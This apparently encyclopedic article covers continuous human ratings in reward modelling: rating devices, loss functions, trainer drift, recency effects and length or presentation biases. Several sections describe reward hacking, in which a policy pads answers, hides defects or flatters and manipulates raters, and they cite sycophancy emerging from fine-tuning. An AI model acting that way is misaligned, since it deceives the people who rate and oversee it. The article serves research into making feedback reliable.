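# Continuous human feedback in reward modelling: how it can be manipulated and how to collect it better

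## What is continuous feedback, and how does it become a reward?

Continuous feedback is a method of training AI systems on graded ratings that people give either moment by moment while a system acts or immediately after it produces an output. It belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that developers use when they cannot write a formula for the behaviour they want. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like things put away. Nobody can state the rule in advance, but the owners can recognise a good result, so their ratings replace the formula. However, a rating records approval at one moment, and approval can rise for reasons unrelated to how well the robot put things away.

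An experiment with simple video games shows how a movement of the hand turns into a training signal. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, asked 50 adults to watch a computer-controlled player, or agent, learn bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, and hide-and-seek. Each trainer hovered a mouse pointer over a window on the screen and moved it as their opinion of the play changed, much as one would move a slider. The software turned the pointer's position into a number between −1 and 1. People take time to react, so it also shifted each number back by one second in the two maze games and by two seconds in bowling, to line it up with the moves that had prompted it. (The researchers settled on those delays after trying the system on themselves.)

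The software then added the trainer's number to the game's own score. The treasure hunt awards 10 points for reaching the treasure and deducts 1 at every step, so a step that the trainer rated 0.6 earned −0.4 instead of −1. Meanwhile, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the trainer's number from the state of the game and the agent's move. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the numbers for another ten. That network is a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an output. Its score then guides training. Once the trainer has left, nobody corrects the network's prediction errors, so they directly affect the agent's behaviour.

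### Three kinds of signal

The hovering pointer produces a stream of values. In the *GUIDE* recordings that *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused, ten values cover about five seconds of play. Film and television researchers collect the same sort of signal from preview audiences, who turn a hand-held dial while they watch.

A single graded score can be as fine-grained as a dial reading, but people give only one per output. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers by setting a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The dataset records the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never see. A slider can also grade a comparison. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), by Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, users moved a slider to show how much they preferred one robot movement to another.

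The coarsest signal is the optional reaction, such as a heart or a thumb that a user can tap under a chatbot's answer. It has only two or three possible values, and users often don't react at all. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people who train agents with plus and minus buttons give an unpredictable signal and stop pressing once the agent has learned the task. A missing reaction may therefore mean that the user is satisfied, is bored or has left.

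Only the stream is strictly continuous, in both time and value. The single score is continuous only in value, and the reaction in neither. The three belong together because they all capture a first impression, before the person has checked the answer or acted on the advice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the *PRISM* participants two years later to talk with language models fine-tuned on the original slider scores. Fine-tuning had made the models wordier, more inclined to build a relationship with the user, and more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with or flattered people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but an immediate rating, however fine its scale, cannot show whether the traits serve people over months.

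### Two ways to train a reward model

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions miss the data, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Reward models mostly use one of two. Regression takes the rating at face value. If a person gave the rating $f$ and the model predicts $\hat f$, the loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = (f - \hat f)^2$$

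Suppose a trainer's pointer was at 0.6 during clip A and −0.2 during clip B, and the reward model predicts 0.3 and 0.1. Each prediction is off by 0.3, so each adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the loss. Training moves the predictions towards 0.6 and −0.2, where the loss is zero.

The Bradley-Terry model discards the numbers and keeps only the fact that A beat B. It is a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

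$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}, \qquad L_{\text{BT}} = -\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives A a 55% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.60. Moving the scores to 0.6 and −0.2 raises the chance to 69% and cuts the loss to 0.37. A gap of 3 would cut the loss to 0.05, so the scores keep spreading until contrary comparisons or some other limit holds them back. Adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the chance nor the loss. This helps when a trainer grows stricter over an afternoon, because the trainer judges two clips from the same few seconds by roughly the same standard. Ji and Chen converted their streams of ratings into pairs for this reason.

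In two studies, regression produced better reward models than Bradley-Terry, though sometimes only slightly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score chatbot answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and also compare the same answers in pairs. The comparisons caught some detail that the scale missed, as annotators still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same score. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, regression on helpfulness scored 93.0 and plain Bradley-Terry 91.5, or 92.7 when strong preferences counted for more. Starting from the regression model and then training on weighted pairs did best, reaching 94.1 with a final refinement. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found regression well ahead on the same data across its pool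 of starting models, but by much less for the stronger ones. Developers have since added the generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score; *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as the conventional alternative.

The choice of loss matters less for manipulation than what raters reward. Either loss trains the reward model to reproduce their preferences, so if they reward long answers, the model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

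### The policy, and what training looks for

The system being trained is called the policy. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) defines a policy as giving the probability of each action in each situation; for a chatbot, the actions are pieces of text. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, this amounts to a search for outputs that score highly. The search uses only the score, so it doesn't distinguish a correct answer that scores 0.8 from one that gets the same score by only sounding correct.

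Developers of language models usually restrain the search with a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which lowers the reward as a policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training. For each output, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, multiply it by a coefficient β and subtract the result from the reward. The penalty is the average of these amounts over the policy's outputs. If an answer has become ten times likelier, the logarithm is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 its reward falls by 0.23. Kirk and colleagues trained the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and β has the same role in that method.

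The KL penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it penalises a shift towards accuracy as much as an equally large shift towards padding. It can therefore slow the exploitation of a flaw in the reward, but it can also slow real improvement.

### Noise, bias and gaming

A rating depends on more than the behaviour it is about. In the scheme of Metz and colleagues, every piece of feedback is a measurement that depends on the state of the human (what they know, how tired they are), of the interface and of the agent. A rough way to write this is

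$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise is random error, caused by things like a lapse of attention or a slip of the hand, and it averages out over many ratings. If single ratings scatter around the right value by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, the mean of a hundred independent ratings will typically be off by about 2. Bias pushes ratings in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues raised agreement among their annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by dropping outlying annotations and the most disputed tasks. That is a good way to remove noise, but high agreement doesn't rule out bias, because annotators who share a bias also agree with one another.

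A policy games a rating when it raises the rating without improving what the rating is meant to measure. Many researchers call this reward hacking. It requires raters to be biased by some feature of the answer that the policy controls. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because the second was fresher in their minds or because stronger models had written more of the second answers. If this is a bias, a chatbot cannot exploit it, since it does not choose where its answer appears. But it could exploit any bias toward longer or warmer answers, since it controls both length and warmth.

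In the mildest form of gaming, the policy exploits a feature that merely accompanies approval. Thorough answers tend to be long, so raters come to favour length and the policy learns to pad its answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training on human feedback dramatically amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Raters can see the padding, so they may be able to discount it if told to.

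Hiding defects is worse, because the rater no longer sees what they would object to. Defects can be hidden without anyone intending it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over three rounds treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and the density masked contradictions and factual errors. The study shows a weakness in raters that a policy could learn to exploit during training, but it does not show a policy doing so.

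In the most serious form of manipulation, the output changes the rater's mood, beliefs or standards, so the rater sincerely gives a higher rating. Flattery counts only if it changes how the rater judges the rest of the answer. More careful checking would expose a hidden defect, but it helps less here because the rater's own judgement has changed. It is therefore necessary to compare that judgement with the judgement of someone who never saw the exchange.

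### The presentation effect

The presentation effect is the change in an output's rating when its form changes but its substance does not. Researchers can measure it by having people rate the same content written in two forms and taking the difference. That difference means little by itself, and the natural comparison is the drop in rating when the form stays the same but the content becomes wrong. If shortening an answer lowers its rating more than making it wrong does, a policy can gain more reward by improving the form of its answers than by making them correct.

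*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) comes close to such a comparison. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, edited the results by hand, and asked people which of two answers was better. They used these choices to compute Elo ratings, which are used in competitive chess and follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A correct answer of about 100 words scored 1,091 points with crowd workers and 1,162 with experts. The table shows how many points each change took away.

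| Change to the correct answer | Points lost, crowd workers | Points lost, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | 121 | 133 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 |

Among crowd workers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating almost twice as much as adding major falsehoods, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress. By the formula, the correct answer would beat its short version about 67% of the time and the falsified version only 59%. The crowd workers could not click through quickly, because the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Experts penalised falsehoods more than brevity, and the correct answer's expected win rate over the falsified one was 83%. They took as many points off the short answer as the crowd did. The expert figures are rough because they come from only 200 of the 5,280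 comparisons.

The study doesn't strictly test the presentation effect, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately and a 50-word answer may also contain less information. *RM-Bench* (2024) has a tighter design, though it tests reward models rather than people. It pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and presents each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Crossing the styles gives nine pairings, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well when the correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one, and fails when the reverse is true.

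*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to a single pair of answers. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise formatting, wordiness or tone, then measures how much the reward model's margin over the rejected answer changes. If the margin falls from 1.2 to −0.1, the change is 1.3, and the reward model now scores the rejected answer higher even though only the form of the preferred answer changed.

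Human preferences and reward models' preferences need to be measured separately, because reward models can exaggerate what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the two on rewritten answers. Reward models departed from human preferences by about 15% for structured layout and by more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

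## How steady are ratings given moment by moment?

Audience researchers collected moment-by-moment ratings decades before anyone trained an agent on them. In the late 1930s Paul Lazarsfeld, director of Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, and Frank Stanton, research director at the broadcaster CBS, built the program analyzer, a machine for recording reactions to radio programmes. According to Time's *Radio*, a news report on their early results, listeners held two push buttons and pressed the right one when they liked what they heard and the left one when they didn't. Each press shifted a pen off its resting line on a moving paper tape until the listener let go. Researchers then interviewed the listeners, using a timed script, about why they had pressed.

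The interviews mattered because listeners could press the same button for very different reasons. One man with an interest in the weather approved of a scene about President Roosevelt's fight against polio because it described fog. A woman liked the villain of a soap opera because he never slammed doors. Listeners were also easy to please, and very few programmes, even poor ones, drew more dislikes than likes.

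Dials later gave audiences a finer scale. Time's *Television* describes a Los Angeles company that invited passers-by to free previews, where they turned a dial between "very dull" and "very good". *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the modern version for communication researchers. About 25 people sit together with hand-held dials that run from 0 to 100. They start at 50 and keep turning the dial in response to one statement, such as "I trust the speaker", while a computer records its position, typically once a second. People can judge only one quality at a time this way, so one researcher who wanted to measure five aspects of trust in a farming video used five separate groups of 30. Her questionnaire afterwards showed that many participants had trusted an older man in the video because he reminded them of their grandfather. A reward model trained on dial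 readings would receive the trust ratings but not the reasons for them.

### How well the ratings repeat

How steady such ratings look depends on what researchers compare. *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device* (Papastefanou, 2013) collects the published figures for real-time response (RTR) measurement, as political scientists call the method. In three studies from the 1940s, researchers split their data in half, and the halves correlated at 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When people in a 1992 study rated the same videos again after a week, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.53 on average. The lowest figure comes from *Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement* (Maier, Maurer and colleagues, 2007), which compared two audiences that had rated the same German election debate with different devices and instructions. Their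 second-by-second reactions correlated at 0.38, although the match was better within particular passages (0.46 to 0.69).

Averaging may explain part of the gap. If researchers split an audience into two groups of $n$ people, and any two people's curves correlate at $\rho$, the average curves of the two groups correlate at

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If individual curves correlate at just 0.2, the average curves of two groups of 30 people correlate at 0.88. An audience's average curve can therefore be repeatable even when its members agree on very little. A film studio can use that average, but an agent with one trainer has only a single curve to learn from. The one-week figure is also hard to interpret because a joke is less funny the second time, so a lower rating may be sincere.

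Papastefanou also ran three small studies, in which 33 adults and two groups of 18 final-year school pupils watched election debates at home and pressed a green or a red button on a keypad attached to a wristband. He reports high consistency over time, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 in the first study and between 0.68 and 0.99 in the other two. However, he calculated alpha from the number of presses per minute. Someone who presses often in every minute raises it, whichever remarks they are responding to, so it may reflect stable pressing habits more than stable judgements.

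Papastefanou's test of validity, meaning whether the ratings measure what they should, is more revealing. Candidate B's 21 supporters gave B an average of 80 approving presses, while candidate A's 20 supporters gave B only 25. Candidate A drew about the same number from both camps. Papastefanou counts a strong link with party loyalty as evidence that the method works, which is reasonable in a survey of political attitudes. For a training signal, the link is a warning, because much of the rating can come from loyalties the rater already had.

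The presses still helped predict whom a viewer would name the winner, even after Papastefanou allowed for which candidate the viewer preferred beforehand. In the pooled data, ten extra approving presses for A roughly doubled the odds that a viewer would name A, while the prior preference multiplied the odds by 39.

In most earlier studies, people sat together in a lecture hall or studio, where the presence of others might exaggerate their reactions. *Breaking out of the lab* makes this look less worrying. Young, well-educated voters in that study used a phone-app dial at home during Germany's 2013 debate, and their ratings resembled those of a similar group in a laboratory.

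### Lag, idle dials and the last few seconds

A dial reading always refers to something slightly in the past, though the delay can be very short for simple judgements. In *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality*, viewers moved a slider as the picture quality of a video changed. The researchers compared the slider's movements with separate ratings of very short fragments and concluded that viewers followed the changes almost instantly. Judging a strategy probably takes longer than noticing a blurred picture, and researchers who train agents have assumed delays ranging from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

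A push button returns to neutral when the person lets go, but a dial stays where they left it. A reading of 70 may mean that the viewer still approves, or that they stopped paying attention a minute ago. Papastefanou cites German researchers who favour push buttons and list this among their doubts about dials. Lawson and colleagues advise researchers who use dials to remind people to move them during long videos and to look out for dials that never move. But a person whose dial never moves may have been either distracted or unaffected by the video. Turning the dial can also draw attention away from the video. *The “MediaLiveTracker”* (2012), a presentation on an online tool with a button, a slider and a dial, also warns that devices can affect how people perceive and evaluate what they watch.

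*Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Hands and colleagues, 1998) tested continuous ratings of 24-minute videos and found them reliable and free from drift and fatigue. Picture quality is a favourable case, because viewers can apply the same standard of sharpness throughout. Someone training an agent may find it harder to keep a fixed standard, because the agent is supposed to improve and the trainer therefore has a reason to expect more of it over time.

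Viewers' overall ratings give more weight to the end of a clip, so they are not simple averages of momentary ratings. Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) measured this recency effect in *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, where people gave one overall rating to each 30-second clip. Ratings were typically about half a point lower on a five-point scale when identical picture faults came in the last ten seconds instead of the first ten.

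Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, built a model of it from two kinds of rating. People rated a three-minute video continuously with a slider, and they also gave overall ratings to segments that lasted between 10 seconds and the full three minutes. The model weights each moment by how recent it is, and the weight decays exponentially. In the simplest weighting of this kind, a moment $t$ seconds before the end counts in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how slowly the memory fades. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 seconds, and a 30-second clip deserves 80 out of 100 except for ten bad seconds at 40. The plain average is 67 wherever the bad patch falls. The weighted average is 76 if the patch comes first and 53 if it comes last. (Hamberg and de Ridder also made their average non-linear, which can let a short lapse count for more than its share of the time.)

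Psychologists have a better-known account of the same gap, the peak-end rule associated with Daniel Kahneman. Under this rule, people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and its length hardly matters. If the worst moment counts as the peak, the rule predicts a verdict of 60 when the bad patch comes first and 40 when it comes last. Both accounts predict a lower verdict for a bad ending, so the experiment with 30-second clips doesn't decide between them. Lengthening the bad patch at the start would help tell them apart, because it lowers the weighted average without changing the peak or the end. The rule is hard to test on ordinary recordings because the peak, the end and the average tend to rise and fall together, so a good match with the peak and the end doesn't prove that viewers ignored everything else.

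This matters for training because a stream of ratings and a single score can favour different outputs. If readers judge a chatbot's answer as viewers judge a clip, a weak start will lower its score less than a weak ending. The video experiments make that plausible, but the effect may be weaker for text because people can reread it.

### How TAMER, COACH and GUIDE use a trainer's rating

People who train agents produce a similar record, and the software's designers have to choose what each rating means. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats each rating as a target for prediction. The software assigns the trainer's reaction to what the agent did just before, dividing it among several actions if the agent decides quickly. A model learns to predict the rating of each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent doesn't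 plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer's rating already allows for the consequences.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, started from a different assumption when they built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They took a rating to be a comment on whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

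$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its current policy, $\pi$. $V$ is the total it can expect if it follows $\pi$ for that first action too. Suppose a robot at a junction has three options worth 0, 5 and 10. While it nearly always takes the worst option, $V$ is about 0, so the middle option has an advantage of about +5. Once it nearly always takes the best option, $V$ is about 10, so the middle option's advantage is about −5 and the best option's advantage has fallen from about 10 to about 0. A trainer who rates by advantage will therefore praise a mediocre move early on and scold it later, and will stop praising the best move once the agent takes it routinely.

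COACH uses the rating to change the policy directly. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the rating's size. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a locally optimal policy if the trainer's ratings equal the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy usually does. Trainers can't see the policy, however, so they have to infer what it usually does from the behaviour they have watched.

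GUIDE, the system with the hovering pointer, uses the rating as a dense reward, meaning the agent receives it at every step instead of only when it finds the treasure. The agent learns to maximise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting slightly less, so it may accept a step the trainer dislikes to reach several the trainer likes.

The table shows what each system does with a rating of 0.6 for a left turn, and what happens if the trainer later rates the same turn 0.2.

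| System | Effect of a rating of 0.6 | Effect of a later 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Moves the predicted rating of the turn towards 0.6 | Pulls the prediction down, so another action may overtake it |
| COACH | Makes the turn more likely | Makes the turn more likely still, by a smaller amount |
| GUIDE | Adds 0.6 to the game's score for that step | Adds 0.4 less than before, so the turn seems less valuable |

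When a trainer starts rating a turn lower, TAMER and GUIDE handle the change correctly if the trainer now thinks less of the turn, while COACH handles it correctly if the trainer has merely grown used to it.

### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan and colleagues tested which of these trainers is more realistic by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After each step, the participant moved a slider between punishment (scolding and a mild electric shock, down to −50) and reward (praise and treats, up to 50). The researchers had secretly scripted the dog. In its first two runs it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third run it always took the passable route, which avoided the green squares but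 wasn't the shortest.

The first step of that third run was identical in every group, yet its average rating was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others. The design avoids several of the problems with dials, because the slider returned to the middle before each step, so nobody could leave it in an old position, and the dog moved one step at a time, so reaction lag could hardly have mattered. Participants had also seen examples of all three kinds of behaviour beforehand, so the group with the passable dog knew that the dog could do better. The paper does not report the number of participants, and ratings within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. The experiment is good evidence that earlier behaviour can turn praise into criticism, but it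 gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

The evidence that praise fades is less direct. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on, but they acknowledge that the trainers may have been tired. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and they write that the COACH user studies illustrated fading praise. But the experiment with the dog measured a change in the sign of the feedback over three short runs, and it would take a longer run to observe a trainer gradually losing interest in a well-behaved agent.

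Praise that is weaker than before can make an agent unlearn a behaviour it has already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They wanted the robot to stay put whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many rewards in quick succession for staying near the ball, which TAMER added up into one large value. They then trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed put, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

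The single reward was smaller than the total that TAMER had learned to expect. If TAMER predicted a rating of 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a new target of 1 could pull its prediction for staying below the one for driving, even though the trainer meant to encourage staying. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely. COACH also learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed at the two that combined simpler skills. One of the paper's authors did the training and used the strategies that COACH supports, so an untrained person might see a smaller difference.

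Relative praise causes a different problem when an agent accumulates it as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues refer to earlier research in which agents fell into "positive reward cycles", loops of behaviour that bring net praise each time and lead to something the trainer never intended. For example, an agent might repeatedly make a mistake and correct it. If the trainer praises each correction more strongly than they criticise each mistake, the agent gains reward by continuing to make the mistake. The early radio listeners seldom gave even a poor programme more dislikes than likes, which suggests that people may lean towards generosity, although enjoying a programme is a different task from teaching.

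Fading feedback also gives designers a reason to build agents that seek more of it. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an agent that learned from several users in an online chat room and had difficulty as their feedback diminished. An agent that changed its behaviour to keep people responding would collect more data, but the ratings would then depend partly on its efforts to attract them. If a trainer responded mainly to mistakes, the agent would have a reason to make them.

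There is a known way to add rewards safely. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains, an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the discounted difference in a fixed "potential" between one situation and the next:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ works like height on a hill, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If we ignore the discount, an agent that walks in a circle gains as much going up as it loses coming down. A trainer's ratings may not cancel like this, and the guarantee also requires a potential that doesn't change over time. GUIDE adds the raw ratings, so it generally lacks this protection. Its two maze games happen to provide some, because even the highest possible rating only cancels the penalty for each step.

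### What GUIDE's trainers achieved

Zhang and colleagues measured success by the games' own results, so an agent that merely pleased its trainer would have done badly. They compared GUIDE with the same learning algorithm without a human trainer, and with a version of TAMER they adapted to continuous movements. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the algorithm without a trainer, and it reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat the adapted TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. Ten minutes of ratings from untrained people therefore provided much useful information, at least when the agent also learned from the game's score.

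Some trainers gave more useful ratings than others. Before the experiment, the trainers took six short tests of abilities such as reflexes and mental rotation, and the 15 with the best results trained better agents than the group as a whole. In hide-and-seek, trainers with faster reflexes tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick responders' ratings lined up better with the moves they were rating.

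That explanation is hard to reconcile with GUIDE's constant delay. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in hovering because the software can shift every rating back by the same amount, instead of spreading it over a range of recent moves as TAMER does. But if reaction times differ between people, one setting will be wrong for some of them, and a single trainer may also take longer over a puzzling move than an obvious one. Other researchers have chosen very different delays. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for their robot, while Arumugam and colleagues found that just over one second worked for agents in the video game Minecraft. Errors in the delay matter more when the agent acts quickly. The robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so a delay that was off by half a second would have attached each rating to an action about 15 decisions away from the right one.

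GUIDE's reward model relies on the stronger assumption that a trainer's rating depends only on the situation and the agent's action. The dog experiment contradicts this. If a trainer gives a cautious move 0.5 early on and −0.5 ten minutes later, a model trained by regression on both will predict something near 0, a rating the trainer never gave.

### Did the trainers' standards drift?

Ji and Chen looked for such changes in the GUIDE recordings. They suspected that trainers reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal, so that the same behaviour earns praise early and criticism late. To check, they passed clips of three consecutive images through DINO, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers (an embedding). They then used t-SNE to reduce each list to a point on a two-dimensional plot, placing similar clips close together, and coloured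 each point by the trainer's rating.

In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, neighbouring points often had very different colours. The pattern was weaker in bowling. Ji and Chen conclude that trainers' standards shift over time, so they converted the ratings into pairs.

The plots show that clips which look alike received very different ratings. They can't show that time was the reason, because the colours represent the ratings and nothing marks when the trainer gave them. Random error or a badly chosen delay, which attaches ratings to the wrong clips, would produce the same mixture of colours. The main figure also covers only one trainer, though Ji and Chen include plots for others in an appendix.

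Neighbouring clips may also not show the same behaviour. DINO represents what is in the images, and a small visual difference can matter a great deal to a trainer. For example, an agent one step from the treasure and heading towards it looks much like one that has just turned away. t-SNE adds further distortion because a flat plot can't preserve all the distances between long lists of numbers, so two points may appear side by side without being especially similar.

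A better test would use the times of the ratings, which a continuous recording contains. Researchers could pick pairs of clips whose original embeddings and actions nearly match, and check whether the ratings differ more when the clips are further apart in time. For a pair of ratings $f_i$ and $f_j$ with independent random errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared difference is

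$$E\left[(f_i - f_j)^2\right] = 2\sigma^2 + d^2$$

where $d$ is how far the trainer's standard moved between the two. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the standard hasn't moved, the result is 0.08 whether the clips are ten seconds or eight minutes apart. If the standard has moved by 0.3, it rises to 0.17. A difference that grew steadily with the gap would be good evidence of drift, and one that stayed flat would point to noise or mismatched clips. Even a clear rise wouldn't reveal why the standard had moved. To separate a trainer who has tired from one who now expects more, researchers could show the trainer an early clip again at the end and say that it came from a beginner.

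## How much does presentation change a rating when the substance stays the same?

Presentation can affect a rater's scores even if the rater's standards never drift. Experiments are the best way to measure this effect, because in ordinary preference data good answers also tend to be longer and better laid out than bad ones, which makes the effects of substance and presentation hard to separate.

### A rigged approval line

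Some broadcasters show a moving line, nicknamed the worm, on screen during televised election debates. It plots the average reaction of a small panel of undecided voters. Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, replaced it with a line they controlled. They randomly split 150 students between two lecture theatres to watch the final British leaders' debate of 2010 live, and told them the study was about memory. Davis moved a baseline up and down from his office in response to the speakers. For one room, software made the line rise 25% more steeply and fall 25% less steeply whenever Gordon Brown, the prime minister, was speaking, and did the opposite for his rivals. The other room saw a line biased in the same way towards Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats.

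Afterwards, 47% of the students who had seen the pro-Brown line thought Brown had won, compared with 9% of those who had seen the pro-Clegg line. The shares who thought Clegg had won were 35% and 79%, respectively. Only 13% of the students were sure that someone had manipulated the line, and the pattern was the same among those who suspected nothing. The line also influenced students who said they disagreed with it.

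It also changed whom the students wanted as prime minister, after allowing for their preference before the debate. The evidence on voting intention is weaker. Over half the students rated how much the debate as a whole would influence their vote at 5 or more out of 7, but Davis and colleagues report no comparison between the rooms. Each group also watched together, so laughs and groans could have spread the line's influence from one student to another.

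The experiment shows that other people's displayed ratings sway viewers, but the students gave no ratings while they watched, so it doesn't show that a speaker's style sways people who are turning dials. Students did turn dials in an earlier experiment by Fein, Goethals and Kugler, which Davis and colleagues describe. They watched excerpts from a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, along with a line that they took to be their group's average. The researchers had programmed the line in advance, and the students gave the better rating to whichever candidate it favoured. This experiment also tested the influence of other people's apparent opinions, not the speaker's style.

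Showing raters a running average is risky because their errors are then no longer independent, so adding more raters no longer cancels them out. A small panel makes this worse. In the University of Bristol's *Voters swayed by interactive 'worm' graph during election debate* (2011), Bowers warned that one or two people could influence the graph's line by backing a candidate no matter what. On a panel of 12, one person who turns a dial from 50 to 100 raises the average by about four points.

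### Laughter and applause

An audible audience gives viewers similar information. *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response* (Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments that varied the audience's reaction. In one, by Axsom and colleagues, listeners responded differently to an argument about probation and prison depending on whether they heard enthusiastic applause or polite clapping with occasional derisive cries. In the other, by Fein and colleagues, viewers did not find Reagan's one-liners particularly noteworthy without the audience's laughter and applause. That experiment treated laughter and applause as one cue, so it can't show which mattered.

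Stewart and colleagues tried to separate the effects of presentation and substance. During the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, 34 people in west Texas used dials to continuously rate how much they liked whoever was speaking. The researchers compared each person's average rating over the ten seconds before a burst of laughter or applause with their average over the five seconds after it began. Ratings rose somewhat more after applause than after laughter, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the studio audience applauded Clinton, ratings rose among Democrats and independents and fell among Republicans.

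The study can't show that the applause caused these changes, because people applaud remarks that viewers at home may like anyway. The party difference is also less certain than it looks, because the test appears to have treated 170 reactions, from 34 people to five bursts of applause, as if each came from a different person.

### Length

The best recent evidence on length is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to produce memos, checklists and other work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about depth, precision and similar traits. Practising lawyers preferred the output from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. However, that output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so the lawyers may have been responding to either quality or length.

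Twelve of them therefore judged 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. The excellent output stayed the same, while the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer, under the same quality instructions. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new weaker memo had about 1,300. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$. They assumed that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

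$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. About two-thirds of the excellent output's advantage over 50% was therefore associated with length, though with so few lawyers the plausible range is 44% to 94%.

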